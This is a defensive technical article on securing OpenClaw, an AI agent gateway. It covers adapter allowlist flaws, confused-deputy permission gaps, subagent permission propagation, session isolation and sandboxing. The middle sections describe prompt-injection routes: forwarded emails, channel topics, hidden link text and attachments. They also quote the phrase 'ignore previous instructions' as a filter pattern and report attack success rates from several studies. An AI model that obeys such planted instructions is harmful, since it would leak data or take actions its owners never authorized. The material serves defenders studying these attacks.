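When messages were edited or deleted, the adapter checked the channel but didn't always check the sender, according to OSV's *GHSA-v8cg-4474-49v8*. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27028 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes the fix, which moved the decision into one shared function that refuses access if it can't complete the check.

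The thread flaw was harder to notice. When someone on the allowlist triggered the agent by replying in a thread, the adapter fetched the earlier messages to give the model background. GCVE's *GHSA-QM77-8QJP-4VCM* (2026) explains that before version 2026.4.2, these could include messages from people who weren't on the allowlist.

Most of these event flaws were less serious than the slash-command one. The edited-message and reaction flaws each score 5.3, and GitLab notes that the button flaw did not by itself give anyone control of the host. An attacker could add text to a session but still needed the model to act on it. The operator's settings may not keep such text out. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53851* (2026) describes a later flaw that let Slack reactions reach the agent even though the operator had turned reaction notifications off.

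Other adapters had similar gaps. Discord slash commands skipped the allowlist for group direct messages, although the maintainers considered the impact narrow because it was limited to people who already had some authorization, according to Vulners' *GHSA-RVVF-6VH3-9J43 OpenClaw*. Corgea lists a flaw in the adapter for QQ, a Chinese messaging service, that let slash commands run before the allowlist check. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw beta 1 authorization bypass via message actions* reports that message actions in the Microsoft Teams adapter lacked a required permission check until version 2026.6.6.

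A more serious flaw in the voice-call plugin let unapproved or anonymous callers reach the agent even if the operator had chosen an allowlist or pairing. AISLE found the flaw and scores it 9.4, the only critical rating among its 15 findings. A caller who withholds their number leaves the sender input empty, so a gateway that denies by default would have refused the call.

### The Slack group-message flaw

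CVE-2026-100575, the September flaw in Slack group direct messages, shows that these gaps persisted after months of repairs. Before version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw did not properly enforce its sender allowlist in these conversations, according to OffSeq's copy of the official record. A participant who wasn't on the list could therefore use tools and data meant for others.

The record rates the flaw's severity at 8.7. An attacker needed only low privileges, and nobody else had to click or approve anything. It lists installing version 2026.8.1 or later as the remedy. An operator who can't update immediately could remove the bot from group direct messages, since the flaw affects only those conversations.

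The record doesn't identify the faulty code, but group direct messages are easy to misclassify. They are private like direct messages but have several participants like channels, so neither set of rules may cover them. Discord's slash-command flaw also involved group direct messages. GitLab lists an error in the iMessage adapter that treated people the operator had approved for direct messages as approved for groups too. Developers can avoid both kinds of error by making the conversation a required input to every decision and testing each type of conversation separately.

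### The confused deputy

A gateway that checks every entry route can still carry out an action that the sender has no right to request. The gateway is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Checking only the program's permissions will not detect this, because the program has the right to act.

OpenClaw's `/approve` command, for example, let some clients bypass a permission check. According to GitLab, a client with the write scope could send chat messages but was not allowed to approve commands that were waiting for permission. The gateway refused if the client called the approval function directly. But if the client sent `/approve` as a chat message, the gateway called the same function through an internal client with higher privileges, and the approval succeeded. The function checked the internal client's privileges, not those of the message's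 sender.

An agent can become a confused deputy without any slash command. Suppose the colleague asks it to summarize the owner's unread email. The agent has access to the mailbox, so the mail server accepts its request. The gateway therefore has to combine the two sets of permissions:

permitted actions = sender's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ denotes what appears in both sets. If the colleague may read project files and run tests, and the agent may do both and also read the mailbox and use the shell, only reading project files and running tests remain.

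This rule can block useful work. An owner may want colleagues to be able to restart an unresponsive website without giving them shell access. The rule would prevent this because the colleagues can't run the restart command themselves. The owner can solve this by creating a tool that restarts that one website and accepts no other instructions, then giving colleagues permission to use it. The agent still acts with more power than the person asking, but only for an action the owner chose in advance.

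Permissions are harder to decide in shared conversations. If the owner and the colleague both write in a thread, the model may act on a mixture of their messages, so the latest sender's permissions may not be those of the person who prompted the action. The gateway could allow only what everyone in the thread may do, but the owner would then lose most of their own permissions. A reasonable compromise is to apply that limit to routine work and ask the owner to approve anything beyond it.

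### Following a request through a subagent

A request can pass through several programs before it is carried out. Suppose the colleague writes in the team channel at 5 p.m., "Run the tests tonight and sort out anything that fails." The main agent gives the job to a subagent, a second agent that handles one part of the work. The subagent schedules the tests for 2 a.m.

| Step | What the gateway should keep | How the colleague's limits can disappear |
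|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | The colleague's ID, the channel and the permissions that apply there | The session stores only the text |
| The main agent instructs the subagent | The original sender, and a label showing that an agent wrote the instruction | The subagent treats the instruction as coming directly from its own user |
| The subagent schedules the tests | The sender and limits, stored with the task | The task runs with the scheduler's permissions |
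| The tool call runs at 2 a.m. | The exact command, checked against current permissions | The gateway relies on the check it made at 5 p.m. |

When one OpenClaw session sent a message to another, the gateway stored it under the role "user" without recording where it came from, according to GitLab. The receiving model could then treat another agent's text as a direct instruction from a person.

To keep the limits intact, the gateway should extend the earlier rule to every agent involved:

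permitted actions = sender's permissions ∩ main agent's permissions ∩ subagent's permissions

Suppose the subagent may read project files, run tests and use the shell. The colleague may not use the shell, so the subagent loses shell access when the gateway includes the colleague's permissions. If the gateway combines only the two agents' permissions, the subagent keeps that access. A failing test could then lead it to change the server's configuration, which the colleague could not have done directly.

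The gateway should keep this record itself and attach it to each tool call. If it relied on the main agent to describe the colleague's limits in the instruction, the agent could leave them out or get them wrong.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Trail of Bits found the same problems in its audit of OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's blog, the audit was "broad" and part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative. Trail of Bits typically assigns an engineer to each project in the program for a full week. Researchers used OpenAI's Codex to help search for flaws, and Trail of Bits staff then reviewed the results, according to ClawBeat's summary.

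| Severity | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 16 |
| Low | 6 |
| Total | 24 |

OpenClaw 2026.8.1 and the long-term support release 2026.7.33 fixed all the actionable issues. Version 2026.8.1 also fixed the Slack group-message flaw, so the audit may have found it, but neither ClawBeat nor OffSeq links the flaw to the audit.

ClawBeat describes four recurring causes, one of which is that permissions did not carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps, as in the subagent example.

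Another problem was that the same entity had several internal names. Suppose a rule blocks a colleague from an agent called "finance", but the gateway also accepts that agent's internal number. If the rule compares only names, a request that uses the number gets through. The gateway should convert the name or number to a single identifier before checking the rule, then use that identifier for the action.

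The auditors also found differences between what the gateway had checked and what it later acted on. Earlier advisories describe three flaws of this kind. In one on GitLab's list, a request contained two versions of a command, and OpenClaw could check one and run the other. In another, it checked a command before the shell had replaced its variables and wildcards, so a harmless-looking command could read files that the rules were meant to protect. NixOS lists a third, repaired in version 2026.6.5, in which differences between the gateway's environment and another device's could let someone do more than an approval allowed.

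The *OpenClaw Security Report* by the security company CertiK identifies inconsistent enforcement between policy and execution as a systemic problem. The remedy is to settle every detail of the command before the check and run exactly that version. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact request and, where it can, to the files named in it, but the project acknowledges that it can't account for every way an interpreter may load other code. So an approved script can still import a file that somebody changed after the approval.

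### Revoking access during a task

The fourth cause was late revocation, in which a long-running task keeps using access the operator has withdrawn. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026) classifies another OpenClaw flaw as "insufficient session expiration", meaning a session remained valid for too long.

A delay in enforcing a permission change can matter because agents work quickly. Suppose an agent works on a colleague's task for 40 minutes, making a tool call every 20 seconds, and the owner removes the colleague's access after 10 minutes. If the gateway checks permissions only at the start of the task, the agent can make another 90 calls on the colleague's behalf. Checking before every call would block every later call, though one already in progress could continue.

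When the owner removes someone from the allowlist, the gateway should therefore also close that person's open connections, stop their subagents, cancel their scheduled tasks and discard any approvals they gave for commands that haven't run yet. In the earlier example, if the owner removes the colleague at 8 p.m., the 2 a.m. test run should not start.

Stopping a task abruptly can itself cause damage. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. The gateway should block further calls immediately and show the owner what the agent has already done, so the owner can decide whether to finish the work or undo it. Some scheduled tasks, such as a nightly backup, may need to continue after the person who created them leaves. The owner should review such a task and explicitly take it over, after which it runs under the owner's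 permissions.

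## Treating message content as untrusted input

A colleague with the right permissions can deliver an attack without knowing it. Suppose a customer emails them about a failed export, and they forward the email to the agent in Slack to ask for help. The event's signature is valid, the colleague's ID is on the allowlist, and they are allowed to use the agent in that channel. But the customer wrote most of the text, including an instruction for any AI assistant to attach the project's configuration file to its reply.

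Links and attachments create the same problem, because the agent may read a whole page or document that the colleague only skimmed. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that this can happen even if only the owner can message the bot. In the forum thread *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, an OpenClaw user suspected that hostile text had arrived through emails forwarded to Telegram. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) gives the example of a forwarded "Good morning" message with hidden instructions that stay in the agent's memory for a week.

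### Parsing errors and prompt injection

Message content can do harm before the model reads it, because an adapter first has to decode structured data, unpack files and save attachments. One risk is path traversal, the kind of flaw found in Hermes Agent's shared adapter file. If an attachment's name contains "../", which means "the folder above", the adapter can end up saving it outside the intended folder. Saving the file under a name the gateway generates fixes this flaw completely, and a developer can test the fix and get the same result every time.

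Correct parsing does not prevent prompt injection. The model may follow instructions in a customer's email even if every parser handles the email correctly. A sentence such as "send the file to Dana" can be a request or just something to read, depending on who wrote it.

The two problems overlap in the special tokens that mark where the system's, user's and assistant's turns begin. Some self-hosted model servers treat the text of these tokens as real tokens wherever it appears, so an email containing that text could forge a system turn. OpenClaw strips the token text used by several model families from external content. This fixes a parsing flaw, but it doesn't stop malicious requests written in plain English.

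### Every field that can reach the model

The body is only one of the fields that a gateway may copy into the model's context.

| Field | Who controls the words | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| Message body | The sender, or the author of anything they pasted | Treat as a request only if the sender has permission |
| Display name | The account holder | Omit it, or use the operator's own label for that ID |
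| Channel topic | Anyone who can edit the channel's details | Omit it, or label it as data |
| Quoted or forwarded text | The original author | Keep it separate from the sender's own words |
| Filename | Whoever named the file | Replace it with a generated name |
| Link preview | The linked site's owner | Treat it like a web page |
| Text in an image | Whoever made the image | Label it as extracted text |
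| Transcript | Anyone audible in the recording | Label it, and don't run commands found in it |

In versions up to 2026.2.2, OpenClaw's Slack adapter could copy a channel's topic or description into the system prompt, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026). Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than other text. Somebody who could edit the topic could leave an instruction there and wait for an authorized person to ask the agent a question. The attacker didn't have to message the agent, so the sender check never applied to them.

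Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw. The flaw's title includes "remote code execution", but OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) gives it a low severity score of 3.7. The title describes the worst case, in which the model follows instructions in the topic and has a tool that can run commands. According to GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026), unintended tool calls are a danger only in installations with tools enabled. Moving a topic out of the system prompt removes its special authority, but a model may still follow it if the gateway includes it elsewhere in the model's input.

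Quoted text needs its own rule because, by default, OpenClaw's allowlists control who can trigger the agent but don't filter the quotes, thread history and forwarded details that the model receives. The `contextVisibility` setting can limit this material to approved senders, with an option to keep one explicitly quoted reply. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41376*, Matrix threads and replies could bring in text from excluded senders before version 2026.3.31, much as Slack threads had. Filtering by sender can't catch text from others that an approved sender pastes in.

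People can't always see everything in the content they pass on to an assistant. In tests of a GitHub assistant, Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in a link with no visible text. The page looked harmless to a reviewer, but the assistant read the raw source. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an email with an empty body and an instruction in metadata that the agent receives but the ordinary email display doesn't show. A gateway can reduce this risk by giving the model only the text that the platform displays to people.

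### Keeping the fields apart in a message record

The adapter should convert each event into a record that keeps these fields separate. The colleague's forwarded email might look like this, with an added screenshot:

```
{
  "origin": {"platform": "slack", "workspace": "T01",
             "conversation": "C42", "kind": "channel"},
  "sender": {"id": "U123", "display_name": "Sam"},
  "text": "Can you look into this?",
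  "forwarded": [{"author_id": null,
                 "text": "The export fails every night..."}],
  "attachments": [{"stored_as": "a7f3", "claimed_name": "error.png",
                   "detected_type": "image/png", "bytes": 48213,
                   "extracted_text": "Export failed: code 12"}]
}
```

Each field has a fixed type, and the gateway rejects a record that doesn't match. The permission check reads the origin and the sender's ID, so words in the email can't change its result. Only "text" counts as the colleague's request. The author ID of the forwarded email is null because the customer has no account in the Slack workspace. The gateway should treat an unknown author as untrusted. But if the colleague pastes the email instead of forwarding it, the customer's words end up in "text" and the record no longer shows where they came from.

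The gateway has to turn this record into text for the model. OpenClaw wraps external content in markers that label it as untrusted. The label makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that content, but it can't block an action the way a file permission blocks a write, because it is only more text in the same context.

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, tested labels on messages from other agents rather than on chat messages. The attacks tried to persuade an agent to install a program that would later steal files. Across 300 attempts on each agent, they fully succeeded 12% of the time against Hermes Agent, whose label warned that the sender was untrusted, 24% against OpenClaw, whose label stated only how the message had arrived, and 45% against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had no label.

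Han then reworded the Hermes label for one combination of attack and model. None of 20 attempts succeeded with the warning, compared with 60% with neutral wording. In a separate test of a malicious tool, adding a warning cut the success rate from 95% to zero. These are large effects, but zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The warning was present in all 36 attacks that succeeded against Hermes Agent in the main experiment. Han also found that a model could refuse an attack once and comply the next time, even with the same context.

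### Attachments

An adapter should enforce a size limit while downloading an attachment, because the sender's app may report the wrong size. It should work out the file's type from its first bytes rather than its name, and accept only the types the agent needs. For example, an SVG image is a text file that can contain scripts and references to other files, so a gateway that needs only photographs should refuse it.

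A small image file can take up a lot of memory when decoded. At 4 bytes per pixel, a 20,000 × 20,000 image takes up 1.6 GB, but if it is all one color, the compressed file may be only a few megabytes. The adapter should read the dimensions before decoding and refuse images above a set limit. It should decode the rest in a separate process with limited memory and time and no network access, so that a flaw in the decoder doesn't expose the gateway's credentials.

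OpenClaw can turn images, audio and video into text before the agent replies. *Media understanding*, a copy of its documentation, recommends limits of 10 MB for images, 20 MB for audio and 50 MB for video. A file over these limits may still get through, because OpenClaw tries the next model when a file is too large for one, and it can still send the main model an image that it failed to describe. The adapter therefore needs a separate limit on download size.

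The recommended settings also trim image and video descriptions to 500 characters, which is more than enough for a malicious instruction, and set no length limit for audio transcripts. OpenClaw looks for commands in the resulting text. This lets an owner dictate commands, but a gateway should not run a command from a forwarded recording of someone else.

*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests an assistant that answers messages for its owner. The assistant can open images, scan QR codes, watch videos, read documents, and look up saved passwords and payment cards. A QR code can hide a link from a filter that checks only the message's text, so the gateway should decode QR codes and apply its usual checks to any links they contain.

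### Links that lead inside the network

A gateway that opens links makes requests from its own position on the network, so it may reach services that the sender can't reach directly, such as a home router's settings page, an internal company service or the gateway's own control plane. On many cloud servers, a request to 169.254.169.254 returns information about the machine and sometimes temporary credentials. Suwansathit and colleagues warn that tool calls directed at internal services can make the gateway send credentials to an attacker.

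Checking the link's text isn't enough, because a domain's owner decides which address its name leads to. A link to "reports.example" could lead to a private address. Before fetching it, the gateway should:

1. Accept only ordinary web links, which begin with "http" or "https".
2. Look up every address behind the name and refuse loopback, private and link-local addresses, including their IPv6 equivalents.
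3. Connect to the address it has just checked, so the domain's owner can't substitute another one in between.
4. Repeat these checks for every redirect, and limit the size and duration of the download.

The agent's browser and shell can also open links, and they may not use the code that makes these checks. A firewall outside the agent's process can cover all three. Even a public address can be dangerous, since a manipulated model can put private text into the link it opens. Eykholt and colleagues therefore recommend restricting outbound connections to approved destinations.

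Programs can submit files and images to OpenClaw by web address, and the operator can list the permitted sites. OpenClaw treats an empty list as if no list had been set, so an operator who wants to block all such downloads has to turn them off with a separate setting.

### What the 2026 experiments measured

The most direct evidence on chat messages comes from *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), which tested OpenClaw 2026.3.24 on a cloud server with test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each faced 169 attacks, which tried to steal wallet files, turn off the firewall, run an unknown script, forward a summary of the inbox or transfer cryptocurrency.

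*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, emails and web pages, but not chat messages. Its 120 cases covered five harmful outcomes, including data theft, changed settings and destructive actions. Five models ran on OpenClaw, and one of them also ran on two other agent frameworks, for 2,520 trials in total. The table gives only the OpenClaw results.

| Study | What carried the attack | Cases per model | Success rate across models |
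|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Group chat message | 15 | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Email | 50 | 2–20% |
| Zhao and colleagues | File on the agent's machine | 50 | 0–50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Online tutorial | 50 | 0–20% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Code repository | 4 | 50–100% |
| Wei and colleagues | Skill | 40 | 55–90% |
| Wei and colleagues | Email | 40 | 45–75% |
| Wei and colleagues | Web page | 40 | 20–60% |

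All 75 group-chat attacks succeeded, but they tested authorization more than prompt injection. The researchers set the group policy to "open", which let any member give the agent orders, so the attacker just mentioned the bot and asked. They describe this setting as the default, but OpenClaw's *Groups* now gives the default as "allowlist", which blocks group members until the operator approves them. The result is a strong reason not to connect a powerful agent to an open group, but it doesn't show how often a model would follow instructions in the customer's email after an approved colleague forwarded it.

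Zhao and colleagues also found that OpenClaw gave group messages the same "user" role as the owner's messages, but marked the contents of files and emails as tool results. They consider this one of the main causes of the difference. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of the role, because the group attacks were plain requests and the others used different templates. The study's overall attack success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, but would range from 1.9% to 22.7% without the group chat attacks.

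The two studies' email results differ widely, probably because they used different attacks. Wei and colleagues refined theirs to fit the task in progress and introduced them after more than 40 turns of ordinary work, while Zhao and colleagues used ten general templates. The choice of model also affects how often attacks succeed. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that, in tests involving legal work, injected content succeeded on OpenClaw 65.0% of the time with GPT-5.2, 59.1% with GPT-5.4 and 12.5% with Claude Opus 4.6.

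Text the agent has already stored can be more dangerous than new text. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested 12 attack scenarios with four models and found that tampering with any one of three kinds of stored information raised OpenClaw's average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. Protecting the files that hold this information blocked 97% of malicious changes but also blocked legitimate updates.

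*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers harmful tasks more generally, using 205 tests in 13 categories on OpenClaw and five related products. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini carried out 71.4% of the reconnaissance tasks, such as searching for accounts and services, but none of the data-theft tasks. With Kimi K2.5, it carried out 20% of them. These figures measure what an agent will do during an attack, not whether it mistakes forwarded text for a request.

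### How far to rely on filters

A filter can check content before the agent reads it. Simple filters look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but attackers can get around OpenClaw's keyword-based protections by rewording their requests, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). A filter that uses a language model can recognize reworded or translated requests. It can also catch text that would mislead the agent without causing a suspicious tool call, such as a false claim that the agent would repeat in a summary.

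The agent's model also provides some protection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 injection attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. The competition covered tool use, coding and computer use rather than chat. Attackers could see the whole conversation, which made their task easier than usual, but they also had to hide the harmful action from the user.

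A persistent attacker has a good chance of succeeding even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A filter that independently stopped 90% of otherwise successful attacks would reduce this to about 22%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it leaves too much risk if one success could empty a bank account. The real benefit may be smaller, because wording that works against the agent's model may also work against the filter's model.

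OpenClaw cites published success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to leading defenses. Wei and colleagues found one way to adapt when they tested three versions of a web page on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model checked other sources when the page gave it a command, but accepted false information written as a statement of fact. A filter that looks for commands might also miss a false statement such as "the supplier's new account number is 4471."

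This also limits a defense that OpenClaw recommends, in which a reader agent without tools summarizes untrusted content for the main agent. The reader can't run a command, but its summary can repeat the false account number. It would be safer for the reader to return only fixed fields, such as a date and an amount, and for the main agent to take account numbers from the company's own records.

Rules on tool calls can stop some attacks that get past a filter. Zhao and colleagues combined an input filter that matched known patterns with rules that could allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the success rate across their 169 attacks fell from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defense interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls. But they don't present it as general protection, because they wrote seven of the rules to protect the resources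 in their test setup and tested the defense with only one model.

Operators should use a filter if they can tolerate its false alarms, but only to reduce what the agent can do. If the filter flags the customer's email, the gateway can withhold the email from the agent or turn off the agent's tools for that run. If the filter finds nothing wrong, the agent should get no more access than it would have without a filter.

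## Separating conversations, credentials and execution

Filters and permission checks will sometimes fail. The model may follow instructions in a hostile email, or a flaw in an adapter may let an attacker run code inside the gateway. How much the attacker can then reach depends on what the operator has separated in advance.

### How session keys keep conversations apart

OpenClaw builds each session key based on where the message came from. Each group chat gets its own history, and a scheduled job gets a new one every time it runs. For direct messages, the `dmScope` setting determines how much of the sender's identity goes into the key.

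The table shows the possible keys for a Discord user with ID 222 who writes to the agent "main" through the bot account "work". The formats come from it-huset's *Session Management*, an unofficial guide, and an older copy of OpenClaw's documentation.

| Setting | Session key | Who shares the history |
|---|---|---|
| `main` (default) | agent:main:main | Everyone who sends this agent direct messages |
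| `per-peer` | agent:main:direct:222 | Accounts with the ID 222 on any platform |
| `per-channel-peer` | agent:main:discord:direct:222 | Accounts with that ID on Discord |
| `per-account-channel-peer` | agent:main:discord:work:direct:222 | Accounts with that ID that write to the "work" bot |

The default suits a single owner, who can start a task on Telegram and continue it on Slack. But OpenClaw's *Session management* warns that if Alice and Bob both use the agent, Bob can see Alice's private messages. OpenClaw recommends `per-channel-peer` in that case, which is the default setting in rsclaw (2026), a separate program compatible with OpenClaw.

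A collision occurs when two conversations that should be separate get the same key. The `per-peer` format leaves out the platform, so a Nextcloud user with the ID "alice" would share a history with an "alice" on any other platform. The `per-channel-peer` format leaves out the bot account. A Slack user ID may be unique only within one workspace, so an operator who connects two workspaces should use the longest format.

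Careless text handling can also cause collisions. Two Matrix room IDs or two Signal group IDs can differ only in capitalization, so an adapter that converts them to lower case may merge two conversations. Joining the parts of a key with colons is risky if a part can contain a colon, as Matrix IDs do, because "a:b" and "c" produce the same key as "a" and "b:c". Encoding any colon inside a part prevents this.

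The operator can also merge conversations by setting `groupScope` to "main", which adds a group's messages to the agent's main session. By default, that session also holds the owner's direct messages. Replies still go to the group, so an answer posted in a team room could draw on something the owner wrote privately.

An agent's sessions share its long-term memory, which is stored as notes in its workspace, even if they use separate keys. A fact the agent saved while talking to Alice may therefore appear in an answer to Bob. People who need separate memories need at least separate agents with separate workspaces.

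### What an agent can look up in other conversations

The session key determines which history the model receives automatically. OpenClaw's session tools let the agent look up other histories. Separate direct-message sessions do not restrict those tools, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*. Bob's conversation may begin without any of Alice's messages, but he can still ask the agent to search for them.

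A visibility setting limits the search:

| Visibility | Sessions the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| `self` | Only the current one |
| `tree` | The current session and any it started, but the agent's main session can reach all of that agent's sessions |
| `agent` | All sessions of the same agent, including those with other people |
| `all` (default) | Every session on the gateway, subject to the rules on access between agents |

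Before version 2026.9.2, the default was `agent`, and access between agents was off. That release changed the default to `all` and turned that access on. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) warns that anyone who had never chosen these settings got the broader access when they upgraded. Explicit restrictions stayed in force.

The new default is useful when a gateway has one owner. For example, a work agent can check the family agent's conversations for a medical appointment before it proposes a meeting. The default is also acceptable for a team that passes the trust test for sharing a gateway, but it is unsafe for anyone else.

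An operator can limit contact between one trusted person's agents by listing which ones may contact each other. However, OpenClaw treats an empty list as permission for every pair. Deleting an agent also removes it from the list, so deleting the last one listed gives all the remaining agents access to each other. Turning off access between agents is safer if they don't need it.

Agents can also cooperate without reading each other's histories. In OpenClaw's example, a specialist agent may send a question to an operations agent and receive the answer, but it can't search the other agent's sessions. The gateway checks the permission again just before it delivers the question. OpenClaw also marks such messages as coming from another session, so the receiving model is less likely to mistake them for a user's instructions.

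### Keeping replies in the original conversation

An ordinary reply returns to the conversation that prompted it, but an agent may also have a message tool that lets the model choose a destination. By default, OpenClaw allows agents with this tool to send messages to other conversations and platforms. If a hostile web page manipulates the agent during a private Slack conversation, the agent could post that conversation's contents to a public Discord channel.

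OpenClaw was once stricter about sending messages across platforms. According to an early FAQ in its *docs*, written when the project was called Clawdbot, a tool call tied to Telegram could not send to Discord unless the operator allowed it. Hermes Agent's *Send Message Tool* can also reach any connected platform.

In test code from April, OpenClaw (2026) controls cross-platform sending with `tools.message.crossContext.allowAcrossProviders`. Operators who set this to false should check that it works in their version by asking the agent on Telegram to post in a Slack test channel. OpenClaw also has a send policy that can block delivery by platform and type of chat, but not for a single session.

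An agent may still be able to send messages after its message tool is blocked. It can ask another session to do something, and that session may then post the result to its own platform. According to OpenClaw, its command-line program can send messages to ten platforms, or to every configured platform at once. An agent with a shell on the gateway's machine could try running that program.

A more dependable design takes the choice of destination away from the model. When a message arrives, the gateway records where the reply should go:

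destination = (platform, bot account, conversation, thread)

The gateway should record which conversation each message came from and send the reply there. The agent supplies only the text of the reply. The gateway should attach this record to the message rather than the session, because one session can include several platforms. Otherwise, if the owner asks about a salary on Telegram and then posts in a Slack channel that shares the session, the gateway might send the salary to Slack. For a job that has to post elsewhere, such as a nightly report, the operator can approve one extra destination.

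### Where to run an adapter

These restrictions work only while the gateway's code behaves as intended. In OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, adapters run inside the gateway's process, so an attacker who can run code in the Discord adapter can read the Slack token from memory or open the stored conversations directly. Sandboxing the agent's tools doesn't prevent this, because the gateway process stays outside the sandbox, according to OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed*.

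A developer could instead run each adapter as a separate process or in its own container. A separate process also needs its own operating-system account, because programs running under the same account can usually read each other's files.

| If an attacker controls the adapter | Inside the gateway process | Own process and account | Own container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens exposed | Every token the gateway holds | The platform's token and the key for the adapter's connection to the gateway | The same two |
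| Files exposed | Every file the gateway can open | The adapter's files and any that all accounts can read | Files in the container and any folders the operator connects |
| Other adapters exposed | All of them | None directly | None directly, and the operator can restrict network access to them |
| Reliability | One crash can stop every platform | Other platforms keep working, but the connection to the gateway can fail | The same, but the container software can also fail |
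| Maintenance | One program to update and monitor | A message format that both sides must support, and separate restarts and logs | The same work, and a container image to rebuild for security updates |

These differences follow from how operating systems separate programs, not from tests of a messaging gateway. An attacker could still escape a process or container through a kernel flaw, or break into the gateway through a flaw in how it handles the adapter's messages.

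A compromised Discord adapter can forge Discord messages even if it runs in a container, because the gateway relies on the adapter to report who wrote them. The attacker can therefore send a command that appears to come from the owner's account. The gateway should at least determine the platform from the connection, so that the Discord adapter can't submit a message as if it came from Telegram. The owner can also limit the damage by not approving commands or changing settings through Discord.

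OpenClaw's nearest equivalent is Fleet, an experimental tool that puts a complete gateway in a container. According to OpenClaw, these containers run without special Linux privileges, have limits on memory and processor use, and can't contact each other directly over their private networks. They can still connect to the internet unless the operator adds a firewall. A tenant with higher-risk work can have a stronger barrier, such as a small virtual machine.

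Running every adapter in its own process would use a lot of memory for a home user. If each process took 100 MB, a figure invented for illustration, 15 adapters would take 1.5 GB. A reasonable compromise is to isolate the adapters that accept messages from strangers or requests from the public internet, and run the rest in a shared process.

### Do plugins make the core smaller?

Moving adapters into plugins reduces the code in OpenClaw's core package. But an installed plugin still runs with the same operating-system privileges as OpenClaw, according to an advisory reproduced in Vulners' *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary*.

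Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the core has 100,000 lines of code, and each of 15 adapters has 6,000.

| Adapters in use | Trusted code if all adapters are built in | Trusted code if adapters are plugins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190,000 lines | 106,000 lines |
| 3 | 190,000 lines | 118,000 lines |
| 15 | 190,000 lines | 190,000 lines |

A plugin design helps operators who install only a few plugins, but it doesn't protect the gateway from the plugins it loads. Rules on which tools the model may use don't restrict a plugin's own code.

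Besides connecting a platform, a plugin can register new tools, commands, web addresses and gateway functions (theagentstack, *OpenClaw Architecture*). Each of these can add a way into the gateway and may need its own permission check.

Installing or updating a plugin can run code before anyone uses it, and OpenClaw doesn't scan for dangerous code at that stage by default, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. A plugin is still trusted code even if a registry has vetted it. Operators should install only the plugins they use, list them in `plugins.allow`, and pin exact versions so that updates can't go unnoticed.

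### Keeping credentials away from tools

Tools should run in an environment that contains no long-lived credentials. NanoClaw's vault is one way to do this. A hijacked agent could still misuse an account during the session, but it would have no key to use a month later.

OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) describes a similar protection that lets credentials reach supported destinations without appearing in the text the model reads. Operators should check whether a service is supported before relying on this protection.

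OpenClaw's cloud workers separate credentials more thoroughly. A session's coding work runs on a temporary machine that holds no permanent credential for the model provider, GitHub or the cloud account. According to OpenClaw, for each job the machine receives new credentials that expire after ten minutes, and it can call only a fixed list of gateway functions. The gateway contacts the model on the worker's behalf and keeps the full transcript. An attacker who took over the worker would see only the part of the conversation needed for the current turn.

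Operators can undo this separation for convenience. OpenClaw's sandboxed commands don't inherit the gateway's environment variables, where programs often keep keys. If a skill fails because it can't find its key, the operator may add the key to the sandbox, where every other command can read it. Using a separate key with few permissions and a spending limit would reduce the damage if one of those commands misused it.

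### Sandboxing the agent's tools

OpenClaw's sandboxing is off by default. If the operator turns it on without choosing a particular system, OpenClaw uses Docker, a common container program, with fairly strict default restrictions. These restrictions appear in OpenClaw's *Docker backend* and its documentation on tool permissions.

| Setting | Default once sandboxing is on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
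| Network | None | Commands can't send data out or download anything |
| System files | Read-only | Commands can't replace the container's programs |
| Linux privileges | All removed | Commands lack the special powers of an administrator |
| Agent's workspace | Not available | Commands work in a separate folder |
| Number of containers | One for each agent | An agent's sessions share a container |

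If Alice and Bob use the same agent, the last default could let commands from Bob's session read files left by Alice's session. Setting the scope to "session" gives each conversation its own container.

Operators may also turn on network access so a command can download a package. That lets a hijacked agent send out anything it can read, a risk Anthropic also describes for sandboxes around Claude Code. It is safer to install packages in the container image beforehand, or to allow connections only to the sites the task needs.

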